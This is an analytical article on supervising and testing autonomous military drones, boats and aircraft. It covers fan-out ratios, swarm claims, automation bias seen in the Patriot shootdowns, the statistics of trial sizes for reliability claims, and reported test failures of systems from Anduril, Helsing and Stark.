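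The argument is weaker for assaults. Getting one robot to a trench is not enough to capture it, and the drone crews that stopped the first wave will probably still be there for the second. Large numbers help mainly if the robots arrive faster than the defenders can hit them, which depends on speed.

Suppose ten Russian crews cover a sector, each launches a drone every 15 minutes, and 43 percent of the drones hit, as in Jajcay's team. Together the crews score about 17 hits an hour. If 28 robots cross the last 2 km at 10 km/h, they are exposed for 12 minutes and take three or four hits. At 2 km/h, they are exposed for an hour, take about 17 hits, and could lose more than half their number. Building more robots is therefore only a partial substitute for better driving.

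## One person supervising many machines

If each robot needs its own operator to steer it, sending 28 at once takes 28 operators. Software that lets one person run several would ease the shortage of pilots. The number of machines one person can run depends mainly on how long each can be left alone and how much attention it needs afterwards.

### The operator-to-machine ratio

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich proposed a simple measure of how many robots one person can supervise, called fan-out. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably with nobody attending to it, and interaction effort, which is roughly how long a person then has to spend on it.

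Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) ÷ interaction effort

If a drone works unattended for four minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one operator can supervise five of them, a fan-out of five, because the other four work by themselves while the operator deals with one. With one minute unattended and one attended, the fan-out is two. An ordinary FPV drone has almost no neglect time, so its fan-out is about one.

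A designer can raise the figure without improving the robot. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot told to drive until it meets an obstacle can be neglected for longer if it drives more slowly. At the front, driving slowly also gives enemy drones more time to find it.

The formula gives an upper limit that operators rarely reach. An operator returning to a drone after four minutes has to remember what it was doing, and this gets harder with each drone added. If remembering stretches the minute of attention to a minute and a half, the fan-out falls from five to 3.7. Extra machines are also useless if there are only two targets, or if the machines get in each other's way.

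The supply robot near Kharkiv needed steering for only 7 percent of its route, but its crew was also watching for mines and Russian drones. The drive therefore hardly shows that the same people could have run even a second robot, although one operator could in theory have steered 14 such robots if they moved at a constant speed.

### How unreliable autonomy uses up the saving

A machine that often needs help, or that its operator doesn't trust, can take nearly as much labour as one that a person steers. The table starts with the drone that gives a fan-out of five, then adds one problem at a time.

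| Situation | Unattended, per cycle | Attended, per cycle | Machines per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No problems | 4 min | 1 min | 5 |
| The drone raises three false alarms, each taking 20 seconds to check | 3 min | 2 min | 2.5 |
| One cycle in ten ends in a fault that takes ten minutes to fix | 4 min | 2 min on average | 3 |
| The operator doesn't trust the drone and checks it after every minute | 1 min | 1 min | 2 |

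Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, criticise the original model for ignoring false alarms. The model also assumes that machines need attention one after another. If the five drones in the first row needed attention at random moments, two or more would need it at once about a quarter of the time, and at least one would have to wait. The problem is worse in a massed attack, because the drones are supposed to arrive together. Within the same few seconds, all of them need somebody to confirm a target, however little attention they needed on the way.

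Soldiers may also stop using software they can't rely on. *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) describes how interest in AI-guided drones surged in March 2024 but had collapsed by June, after a company sold cheap kits without training. A drone commander in the Khartiia Brigade said the software sometimes mistook puddles for vehicles. An operator who has seen that happen will check every report, which puts the drone in the last row of the table.

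Most of the labour in a drone unit is work other than piloting. In DroneXL's *Ukrainian Drone Swarm Startup Swarmer Raises $17.9M In Record Defense Tech Funding* (2025), Serhii Kupriienko, chief executive of the Ukrainian company Swarmer, says that one operator could potentially control 20 or more drones, but that the real numbers are lower because every drone needs a team to carry, prepare and check it. Suppose five crews, each with one pilot and three other people, fly one drone each. If software lets one pilot fly all five drones, the number of pilots falls by 80 percent, but the total number of people falls by only 20 percent, from 20 to 16.

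Some of the work also shifts from the flight to the preparation for it. During a three-week swarm experiment described in the British Army's *Strength in swarms*, soldiers had to give the recognition software large numbers of battlefield images, which a drone pilot from the Irish Guards called "a mammoth task". Olsen and Goodrich count reprogramming a robot as interacting with it, and by that standard a robot can be highly autonomous in use and still take up most of its owners' time.

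### Many drones are not necessarily a swarm

In the strict sense, a swarm is a group of drones that share information and divide the work among themselves, though people often use the word for any large group of drones. If one drone in a swarm is shot down on its way to attack a gun, another takes over its target without an order from the operator. Drones that only take off together can't do this.

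Russia's mass raids are not swarms in this sense. Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, who heads electronic and cyber warfare for Ukraine's armed forces, told Rozouvan (*Still significant limits on UAV swarms*) that Russia launches hundreds of drones at once, but they don't arrive together after flying 200 km, which gives the defenders time to react. He also said the Russians struggle to attack a distant area with more than ten piloted drones at a time. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb used 117 drones, but President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said each had its own operator.

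Russia turned to mesh radio networks after losing access to Starlink, according to The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026). Drones that share such a network aren't necessarily a swarm, because a person may still be flying each one.

RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, published in July 2026, prefers the term "single operator, multi-platform" for what current technology can do. It finds that groups controlled this way have appeared in live-fire trials but not at any meaningful scale in Ukraine. It argues that waiting for true swarms would mean missing gains available sooner, such as letting one team plan and direct tens of long-range drones. This seems right, because a long-range drone flying to a fixed target needs little attention for hours.

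### Combat use, trials and sales claims

Swarmer makes the best-known swarm software used in combat. It lets a group of drones select which of them strikes first and adapt if one fails, according to Euromaidan Press. The company's president said in May 2026 that Ukrainian forces had used its platform in more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, across nearly 50 units (transcript in MarketBeat, 2026).

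Very few of these missions seem to have involved swarms. Euromaidan Press put the number of swarm missions at "over a hundred" in 2025, and by October of that year Swarmer claimed 82,000 missions of all kinds. That would be about one in 800, though the number of swarm missions may have grown a lot since. This low share helps reconcile the company's total with Pavlenko's statement in July 2026 that swarming software is "not combat proven yet." He also defines swarming as an attack without operator involvement, a stricter standard than Swarmer's users meet.

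The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that one Ukrainian unit usually used Swarmer's software with three drones, one for reconnaissance and two carrying bombs. Three people ran the group, which would have needed nine before, but that is still one person per drone. Swarmer had by then demonstrated groups of up to 25 drones, and Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter, gives the company's upper limit as 690.

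| Case | Drones | People in control | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian interceptors, spring 2026 | 1 | 1 | Normal combat practice |
| Swarmer, one Ukrainian unit, 2025 | Usually 3 | 3 | Combat, press report |
| Auterion, Florida, January 2026 | 3 | 1 | Live-fire trial, maker's account |
| US Naval Postgraduate School, 2015 | 50 | One control station | Flight trial |
| DWS-1 interceptor system | Up to 100 | 1 | Maker's claim |

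Auterion told Janes that one operator in its trial directed three drones, which destroyed three separate targets. Atreyd's DWS-1 is a set of 200 small interceptors meant to form a barrier in the air, which a co-founder described to UNITED24 Media as a "minefield of flying drones". The system's figure of 100 drones per operator refers to its capacity rather than to a result achieved in use.

The numbers in the table are also hard to compare because the operators were doing different tasks. RUSI contrasts the 100 vehicles that one person can control today with a 2007 study's prediction that nobody could reliably control more than five, even with perfect autonomy. Yet Euromaidan Press reported in 2025 that pilots struggle with more than five. Both can be true, because the number of drones one person can control depends on how long each can work alone. If each drone needs ten seconds of attention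 in turn, a person controlling 100 has to leave each one alone for 16.5 minutes. That is easy for drones holding a formation over a test range, but much harder for drones that have to find a truck under a net.

### Interceptors as the likeliest early use

Air defence most urgently needs each operator to control more machines. Defence Blog's *Ukraine's autonomous Shahed killer costs $3,500 per unit* reports that when several Shaheds arrive together from different directions, even a skilled crew can manually intercept only one at a time. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's $1,200 drone is getting an upgrade*, the government programme Brave1 says it wants one operator to manage several interceptors, ideally using only one interceptor per target.

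Developers are working on two ways to control groups of interceptor drones. In the simpler one, a single operator assigns the drones to targets from a central station. In the other, the drones communicate and coordinate the attack themselves. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Developing AI-Driven Drone Swarms to Counter Russian Shaheds* reports that central control is closer to use in battle. It works with less capable drones, but the operator and the radio links become single points of failure.

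Part of the technology has already worked in combat. *Next-generation interceptors*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in June 2026, describes a system tested in the Kharkiv region. The operator selects a Shahed and orders the attack, then software flies the interceptor to the target, identifies it and completes the attack. The ministry says this automates 95 percent of the interception cycle. If that means 95 percent of the operator's time, one person could in theory run 20 interceptors. But it could equally mean 95 percent of the steps, in which case the number of interceptors per operator depends on how long the remaining steps take.

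### Uncrewed aircraft that fly with fighters

Air forces are developing larger uncrewed jets to accompany crewed aircraft. A fighter pilot already has an aircraft to fly and threats to avoid, so the uncrewed jet must need very little attention. Its software handles the flying, which includes following a route, holding position and avoiding collisions. The person in control gives short orders, such as to patrol an area or attack a particular aircraft.

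The US Air Force calls its version Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Two competing designs made their first flights in 2025, General Atomics' YFQ-42A in August and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October. Anduril said nobody flew its jet with a stick and throttle, and the software carried out a planned flight and landed when told to. The Air Force obtains the combat mission software separately from the aircraft so it can replace one without the other. Its officials have consistently said that a person will decide when to use weapons.

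Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, built by Boeing's Australian subsidiary, has gone further in public weapons trials. In December 2025, it destroyed an aerial target with an AIM-120 missile while flying with an F/A-18F fighter and an E-7A airborne radar aircraft. Militarnyi's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drone Uses Guided Bomb Against Ground Target* (2026) reports that the crewed aircraft supplied the target data and that an operator on the E-7A authorised the launch. Giving the decision to someone on the E-7A makes sense because its mission operators don't also have to fly the aircraft. The Australian government announced funding for six operational MQ-28s that same month.

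On 1 December 2026, Militarnyi reported that the MQ-28 had dropped a guided bomb for the first time, a GBU-39/B, at a US Navy range in California. The trial showed that the aircraft can carry and release the bomb. It is weak evidence that the aircraft can find targets, because this type of bomb steers to coordinates it receives beforehand.

Tests still involve few machines per operator. Boeing says that in a 2025 demonstration, one operator aboard an E-7A directed two MQ-28s in flight and a third that was simulated. No public trial has measured how well a fighter pilot could supervise several such aircraft while under attack.

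### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Supervision is useful only if the supervisor notices when the machine is wrong. The best-known failures happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and involved Patriot, an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

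In the first case, the software classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. A British board of inquiry found that the criteria for this class were too broad and that the aircraft's friend-or-foe signal had probably failed. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have corrected the classification as the Tornado's path changed.

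Human approval of the attack thus did not prevent the error. In the F/A-18 case, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the crew had orders only to make the launchers ready, but the system was in automatic mode and fired without their approval.

Patriot's record against real missiles was good, which made the false reports more believable. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted nine ballistic missile engagements in the war, against about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties. If the software misidentified one friendly flight in 10,000, it would produce about four false threats alongside the nine real ones, so crews had few chances to learn what a false one looked like.

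### Experiments on over-trust

Psychologists have reproduced this kind of error in the laboratory. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator and gave some of the students a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it noticed the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, about two in three students followed it, even though the gauges contradicted it and they knew the gauges were reliable.

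Both errors could occur with target recognition. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told The Strategist that the AI in Ukraine's Delta system detects roughly 70 percent of enemy hardware in video. Operators who look only at what the software marks will miss the other 30 percent. In the earlier example, 5 of the high-threshold detector's 35 reports were false. A supervisor who behaved like the students would stop only about two of those five.

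Trained soldiers deciding whether to kill someone will probably be more careful than students in a simulator. But they will also be busier, and workload strongly affects how many failures people catch. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people who had two other tasks caught about a third of the failures of a consistently reliable automated system, and about 82 percent when the system's reliability kept changing. People who only had to monitor the system caught nearly all of its failures. A supervisor of ten drones is in much the same position as the people with other tasks and a consistently reliable system, and the more reliable the drones are, the less likely the supervisor is to be looking when one fails.

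### Seconds to approve

Some attacks leave almost no time for a human check. Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reports that faster Russian drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile fire groups from about a minute to as little as six seconds. If one supervisor had to approve requests from five weapons in six seconds, each request would get 1.2 seconds, which is enough time to press a button but not to compare a picture with a map.

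One solution is for the operator to approve the attack earlier. An interceptor flying at 200 to 250 km/h takes seven to nine minutes to cover 30 km, so an operator who chooses the target at launch may have time to check it against radar and can cancel the attack while the link lasts. This works well for a Shahed that radar has tracked since the border, but badly for a truck that appears in the camera only on the final approach.

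Another approach is to let the system attack unless somebody stops it. In October 2026 Helsing, the maker of the HX-2, presented Contra, an air-defence system that controls interceptors independently (Safronov, 2026, *Helsing Developed the Contra Autonomous AI-Controlled Air Defense System*). However, a person who can stop an attack has no more time to decide than one who must approve it, and has to notice an error without being prompted.

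Hepworth and colleagues argue that as the number of robots per person rises, people should move from controlling machines to commanding them. A commander would state the mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and leave the details to the machines, much as officers do with their subordinates. This is a realistic description of what one person can do with 50 drones. But officers can delegate because they trust subordinates to notice when an order no longer fits the situation. Hepworth and colleagues judge that machines can meet several principles of this style of command only in some contexts.

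### Better interfaces and training

The usual reply is that over-trust comes from poor design and training rather than a fixed limit of human attention. Olsen and Goodrich consider a better interface the key to running more robots. A good screen could put the most doubtful target first and show the picture beside the map, so the operator doesn't have to search for either.

Training helps too. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) exposed some participants to rare failures of a decision aid during practice, and those people later checked its advice more thoroughly. The study had only 24 participants, and the researchers warned that such training might not fully remove the problem. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly from enemy aircraft with advice from an AI or a person. Over-reliance was greatest among people with a little knowledge of AI and levelled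 off among those with more. The Patriot inquiry criticised the crew's training, which suggests that better training might have saved the Tornado.

These remedies work only if the supervisor keeps the time they save. Suppose a drone can work alone for four minutes before it needs attention, and a new screen cuts the attention it needs from a minute to 30 seconds. One person can then run nine drones instead of five. An army short of pilots will be tempted to assign all nine, but the supervisor would then be as busy as before, with half as long to look at each drone.

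## Testing, and why reliability is hard to prove

How long a supervisor can safely leave a drone alone depends on how often it fails. The simplest estimate of an attack's success rate multiplies the success rates of its steps. Suppose an attack has six steps: launch, navigate, detect, identify, approach and strike. If each works 95 percent of the time, the attack succeeds about 74 percent of the time (0.95⁶). At 90 percent each, it succeeds about 53 percent of the time. For the whole attack to succeed 90 percent of the time, each step has to work more than 98 percent of the time.

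This multiplication assumes that a failure in one step does not change the chance of failure in another. Fog breaks that assumption because it can spoil map matching, detection and the final approach on the same flight. If the six steps always failed together, 95 percent reliability per step would give 95 percent for the mission. If no flight ever had more than one failure, the mission would succeed 70 percent of the time. When failures tend to occur together, the average success rate is therefore often higher than the product suggests, but many flights can also fail at once, and a commander who launches 20 drones into fog may lose all of them.

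Testing each step separately can also make a system look more reliable than it is. A detector that works well from the right height and direction will do worse if the navigation software brings the drone in late and on the wrong side of a wood. Only trials of the whole attack show this, and they use up the most time and drones.

### How many trials a claim needs

If a drone's true reliability is *R*, it succeeds in *n* independent trials in a row with probability *Rⁿ*. A tester who wants to claim at least *R* needs enough trials that a worse drone would be unlikely to get through all of them. At a confidence level *C*, usually 95 percent, that means *Rⁿ* can be at most 1 − *C*, which gives

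n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

At 95 percent confidence, a drone that falls short of the claim passes at most one time in 20. The last column gives the number of trials needed if one fails.

| Claimed reliability | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

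Each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, takes about ten times as many trials to demonstrate. Even a drone that is 99 percent reliable has only a 55 percent chance of completing 59 trials without a failure, so a sensible tester plans for more trials and allows a few failures.

Large test samples are affordable for a $500 FPV drone but less so for a more expensive one. ECCI's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026), a repost of a Politico article, puts Germany's planned order of 4,350 HX-2 drones from Helsing at €267.7 million, including warheads, software and ground equipment. That is about €61,500 per drone. If every trial used up a drone, 59 trials would cost €3.6 million and 2,995 would cost €184 million, more than two-thirds of the order. Testers can save money by having some drones pull up just before impact, but those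 trials don't test the impact itself.

The formula works only if the tester fixes the number of trials beforehand and reports all of them. A drone that hits 70 percent of the time needs about 115 launches, on average, to hit ten times in a row. A company that films every launch could publish only its best run and truthfully report ten hits in ten launches.

Small samples are more useful for refuting a claim of high reliability than for proving one. A drone with a 90 percent hit rate would miss four targets in a row only one time in 10,000, so four misses are strong evidence against a claimed rate of 90 percent. Four hits would still be consistent with a true rate below 50 percent.

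### Why old results lose value

Fifty-nine successes by day on one range in Bavaria support a claim only about daytime performance on that range. To get the same assurance across two light levels, three kinds of weather, three kinds of terrain, three levels of jamming and three kinds of target, an army would need to test 162 combinations. At 59 trials each, that would take 9,558 flights.

Statisticians reduce the number of tests needed by varying several conditions at once. In a set of 60 flights, half could take place at night, with the jammer on for half of the night flights and half of the day flights. All 60 flights would then help measure both the effect of darkness and the effect of jamming. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, recommends this approach as a way to get the most information from scarce resources. The approach can still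 miss a problem that appears only in a rare combination of conditions, such as low sun on a wet road.

New terrain lowers accuracy through the domain shift that affects all target recognition. Software updates also make earlier test results less dependable. If a company releases a new version every two weeks and its crew flies 50 test flights in that time, no version reaches 59. Testers can carry over results for parts that an update leaves unchanged, but retraining a neural network may change its output for any image. Engineers can run the new version on recorded video overnight and compare its outputs with those of the previous version. This takes little effort and catches many new recognition errors, but it doesn't test how the drone flies.

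A weapon that keeps learning in the field would have no fixed version to test. Lundgren and Wood argue that such weapons "almost certainly cannot" undergo the testing that armed forces need before using one. This is a strong argument for freezing the software before a mission, which developers of small drones can easily do.

An adapting opponent causes a different problem, because the failures stop being random. A detector might miss 1 percent of trucks, all painted in the same unusual way. A tester who picks trucks at random will correctly measure a 99 percent detection rate. But an opponent who identifies the paint can use it on every truck, and the rate then falls to near zero with no change in the software. Russia's striped trucks may be an attempt to do this. A fair test therefore needs a team that tries to make the weapon fail, and it has to be repeated when the opponent changes methods.

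*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices. Confidence in a system requires a claim, evidence, and an argument that evidence from tests applies to the system in service. The paper finds that the argument is the weak part. It covers AI agents that plan and give advice in command posts, which are harder to test than a drone with a fixed network because they remember past sessions and choose their own sources. But the same gap between testing and service exists when a drone at the front runs different software from the version tested.

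They propose making narrower claims and giving the evidence an expiry date. The claim "hits moving vehicles" is almost impossible to test, but 14 trials without a miss would support the claim that "this version hits a lone armoured vehicle on open ground by day, from 500 metres, at least 80 percent of the time". The result could expire when the developer retrains the network or the other side changes its camouflage. Someone in the army would then need the authority to ground the drone, which would be hard to arrange during a war.

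### What simulation can add

A simulator can run the drone's software through a million simulated flights in the time a crew needs for a few real ones. Simulation is most useful for finding failures. If the simulated drone keeps losing track of trucks at dusk near water, testers know to use their live flights on those conditions. Simulation can also cover situations too dangerous to stage, such as a crowd running across the road during the final dive.

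Simulation is weak evidence that failures are rare. A million simulated flights reduce the statistical error almost to nothing, but running more flights doesn't correct the simulator's mistakes about how fog scatters light or how a jammer affects the receiver.

DOT&E similarly states that live testing across all combat scenarios "is simply not feasible", and that testers must continuously check simulations against physical tests. Suppose a simulator predicts 90 percent hits in clear weather and 60 percent in heavy rain, and live flights confirm both figures. Testers can then be fairly confident in its prediction for light rain, but not in its prediction for snow, where nobody has checked it.

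### Missing the target and attacking the wrong one

A drone that misses half the time can be an excellent weapon, because at $500 a sortie it costs $1,000 per hit, far less than the truck it destroys. But even a drone that hits everything it aims at may be unacceptable if it attacks the wrong people in 1 percent of cases.

Mission reliability doesn't distinguish harmless failures from those that hurt people. Suppose drone A makes 1,000 attacks, hits its intended target in 500 and crashes harmlessly in the rest. Drone B also makes 1,000 attacks, but hits its intended target in 800, crashes harmlessly in 190 and hits civilians in 10. Drone B has the higher mission reliability, 80% compared with 50%, but that measure counts its ten attacks on civilians the same as harmless crashes.

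An error rate that looks tiny on a test range might also be intolerable in mass use. If all of the roughly 200,000 FPV drones that Ukraine uses each month chose their own targets and attacked something, a wrong-target rate of 1 percent would mean 2,000 wrong attacks.

The trial-size formula also applies here, with *R* meaning the share of attacks that don't fall on the wrong target. A claim that the error rate is below 1 percent needs 299 attacks without such an error, and a claim of below 0.1 percent needs 2,995. The trials must also include objects the weapon could attack by mistake, because 299 perfect attacks on a range with one tank and no other vehicles wouldn't show whether a drone would spare a school bus.

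It is better to count the civilian objects that the weapon passes. If a drone passes 20 civilian vehicles per flight and wrongly attacks one in every 2,000, about 1 percent of its flights end in a wrong attack. Showing that the error rate is no higher than one in 2,000 vehicles takes about 5,990 encounters with no error. Testers can do this without blowing up any drones, by flying an unarmed one over ordinary roads or playing recorded video to the software, and logging what it would have attacked. However, a thousand frames of the same parked car count as roughly one encounter.

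Some situations are hard to stage in a test. Actors can play surrendering soldiers, but they will surrender in the way the test director imagined. No army appears to publish how often its human pilots strike the wrong target, so nobody can yet check the common claim that software would make this mistake less often.

### Drone boats off California

The best-documented recent test failures involve boats. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation, describes a US Navy test in July 2025 in which a drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit it from the side, rode up over its deck and fell back into the water. Saronic built one of the boats and BlackSea Technologies the other. Reuters obtained videos of the crash, and two of its sources verified them, so there is little reason to doubt that the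 collision happened.

A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. According to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025), a person had sent "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". A source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside suppliers' autonomy software.

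Separate tests of each component tend to miss that kind of fault. The boat may execute every command correctly, and the autonomy software may send sensible ones, yet the two may interpret a command differently or have conflicting information about who is in control.

The Pentagon indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers, according to Dawn. L3Harris said it stands behind the safety and capability of its product. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment on the accidents, and the Pentagon described its tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach". BlackSea had already delivered more than 100 boats of this type. Crewed vessels also collide regularly, as The Maritime Executive points out. Two accidents aren't enough to tell whether the drone boats are less safe than crewed vessels without knowing how many hours the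 drone boats sailed.

### Anduril

In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* and a Reuters report described a series of failures at Anduril, the American maker of the Altius drone and the YFQ-44A jet. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that in a Navy test that May, more than a dozen drone boats running the company's Lattice software went idle automatically because they had not followed their instructions. Stopping is often a safe response to an error, but the collision in July showed that a motionless boat is a hazard among fast ones.

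Two Altius drones also crashed in US Air Force tests in Florida in November, according to OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. The first dropped from its carrier aircraft and nosedived 8,000 feet (2.4 km) into the ground, and the second spiralled down in another test. This account comes from an Air Force test summary, so it is more reliable than most reports of this kind.

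Ukraine received about 40 of Anduril's smaller Ghost drones in 2022, and Russian jamming soon disrupted them, Mid Bay News reports. Anduril replied that every manufacturer had the same problem in the first months of the war. It released an improved model, the Ghost X, in late 2023. In January 2025, a Ghost X spun out of control during a US Army exercise in Germany, which the company blamed on a rotor fault.

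Anduril doesn't deny most of this. It called the recent crashes "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests, according to The Defense Post, and said it deliberately pushes prototypes to their limits. It also described the reports as part of a wave of critical coverage, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Albergotti (2025), in *Anduril CEO*, that established defence contractors were "fighting dirty". Rivals may well have encouraged the coverage, but that isn't evidence that the Air Force test summary is wrong.

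Anduril's answer was "hundreds of tests", but it didn't say how many were of the same version of the same drone, and the failure rate depends on that number. Two crashes in 200 comparable flights would suggest a failure rate of about 1 percent, while two in ten would suggest about 20 percent.

### Stark and Helsing

The German company Stark took four of its Virtus attack drones to a British Army exercise in Kenya in October 2025 and launched two. Both missed "considerably", according to a source quoted in Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark*. Virtus also missed twice in German trials that month, bringing its recorded misses to four. A battery caught fire in Kenya, though accounts differ on whether this happened in the air or on impact. The exercise took place in 35-degree heat and torrential rain. Two other German companies, Helsing and ARX Robotics,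 completed their demonstrations there, according to The Jerusalem Post.

Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials* reports Stark's response that progress comes from frequent testing and quick learning. DroneXL's *Germany Awards $950M Drone Contract Despite Disastrous Test Results* (2025) reports that days after the misses, Germany still planned to give the company a drone contract worth about €300 million. By December, Germany's top general was citing hit probabilities above 90 percent for Virtus.

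Helsing's HX-2 performed almost perfectly in trials but then scored only five hits in 14 deployments at the front. If its true hit rate were 90 percent, the probability of five or fewer hits in 14 deployments would be less than one in 500,000, so chance can't explain the gap. The drones or conditions at the front must have been different from those in the trials.

Missing software may explain part of the difference. The HX-2 was meant to have software for terminal guidance, for the middle of the flight and for finding targets, but a German defence ministry presentation indicated that not all of it was installed, Espreso reports. The front-line figures are a fair measure of what Ukrainian soldiers had received but, if so, a poor measure of how well the full software works.

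Helsing said it was unaware of the presentation and told The Defense Post that the reporting relied on an unverified internal document (*Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders*). According to Militarnyi, the company also said that the unit that tested the drone had asked for over 1,000 more. Helsing said the HX-2 had hit a tank, a supply truck and two howitzers under jamming (DroneXL, 2026).

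Reporters from the German broadcaster DW later watched a crew use an HX-2 near Pokrovsk (*AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line*, 2026). The crew had picked a day with a good forecast, but the motor wouldn't start and the drone had trouble connecting to its ground station. It took off on the second attempt, but by then clouds had moved in and made navigation difficult, so the crew aborted the mission. On the next mission, in better weather, they hit a truck. The unit's senior sergeant said that Helsing's earlier HF-1 had also started badly, but that it now hit more than 50 percent of its targets in the area, after the company acted on soldiers' complaints.

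In that article, Helsing again said that too few HX-2s had flown at the front to judge them. That claim becomes harder to accept with time, because the company had earlier said it was supplying Ukraine with several hundred drones a month. Helsing did not answer DW's question about the current hit rate.

Both drones have since done better in German trials. The HX-2 passed tests with live warheads against hard targets in November 2026, and Virtus had passed in late August, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026). Höller's *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (2026) dates both tests to November. The drones also hit tank targets with inert warheads during an exercise in Lithuania, InternetUA reports. The live tests matter because a flight is wasted if the warhead doesn't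 explode, as happened on about one in ten of Jajcay's sorties. But neither test shows how often the drones would hit their targets or how well they would work under Russian jamming.

Großwald reports that Germany's parliament will let the army buy the drones in series only after they pass full qualification, and that firm orders so far cover only the drones needed for testing.

### Software faults and mechanical ones

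Most of these failures had little to do with a machine choosing the wrong target.

| Case | What went wrong | Likely kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Boats with Lattice, May 2025 | More than a dozen went idle | Software |
| BlackSea boat, June 2025 | Engine started under tow | Human error and software |
| Saronic and BlackSea boats, July 2025 | One stalled and the other hit it | Software and human error |
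| Ghost X, January 2025 | Spun out of control | Mechanical (rotor) |
| Altius, November 2025 | Two crashes | Not established in public |
| Virtus, October 2025 | Four misses and a battery fire | Battery fault; cause of the misses unclear |
| HX-2, front-line tests in 2025 | Failed launches | Partly mechanical (catapult) |
| HX-2, front-line deployments | Nine misses in 14 | Mainly video link, target acquisition and controls |

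Mechanical faults usually affect one machine at a time. If each of 12 boats had an independent 5 percent chance of breaking down in a test, the chance that all 12 would do so would be practically zero. But identical software that receives the same confusing input fails in the same way on every boat. A fleet can therefore look very reliable for months and then stop all at once, and a commander who sends extra machines as insurance gets much less protection than if failures were independent.

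A software fix can reach the whole fleet in days, whereas a weak rotor has to be replaced on every aircraft. But the fix creates a new version of the software, and some earlier test results no longer apply to it.

### How the United States tests autonomous weapons

American weapons normally go through several kinds of test, starting with the manufacturer's own. Developmental tests then check whether a weapon meets its specifications, and operational tests check whether ordinary troops can do their job with it in realistic conditions. The 2023 directive on autonomous weapons also requires these weapons to work as expected against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures, and requires testers to check the software again after changes. In principle, this addresses most of the problems described above.

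The armed services run most operational tests themselves. DOT&E approves the test plans for major programmes, judges the results independently and reports them to Congress. Congress created the office in 1983. Before then, according to POGO, a group that monitors US government spending, the military had issued weapons such as the M16 rifle without adequate testing, and they failed in combat.

In its latest annual report (March 2026), DOT&E lists autonomy and AI among the technologies that testers must keep pace with, and asks for sustained investment in ranges and in equipment that imitates new threats. It also finds gaps in the ability to test long-range attacks that link several weapons and sensors (DOT&E). For weapons that depend on software, it wants to build diagnostics into the product and to measure operators' workload and frustration, often by survey. This would help catch supervision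 problems that hit rates don't measure.

The office also wants to reduce or even abolish the separation between manufacturers' tests, developmental tests and operational tests. That would reveal faults earlier, when they are cheaper to fix, and provide more data for the same money. But more of the data would come from companies trying to sell the systems, so someone independent would have to check how the companies counted their results.

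In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational testing office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. Sources disagree about its earlier size. A defence official told DefenseScoop that it had 94 people, while the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. According to CBS News, Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support and expected to save more than $300 million a year from an operating cost of roughly $377 million. In his memo, he called the lost functions redundant and not required by law.

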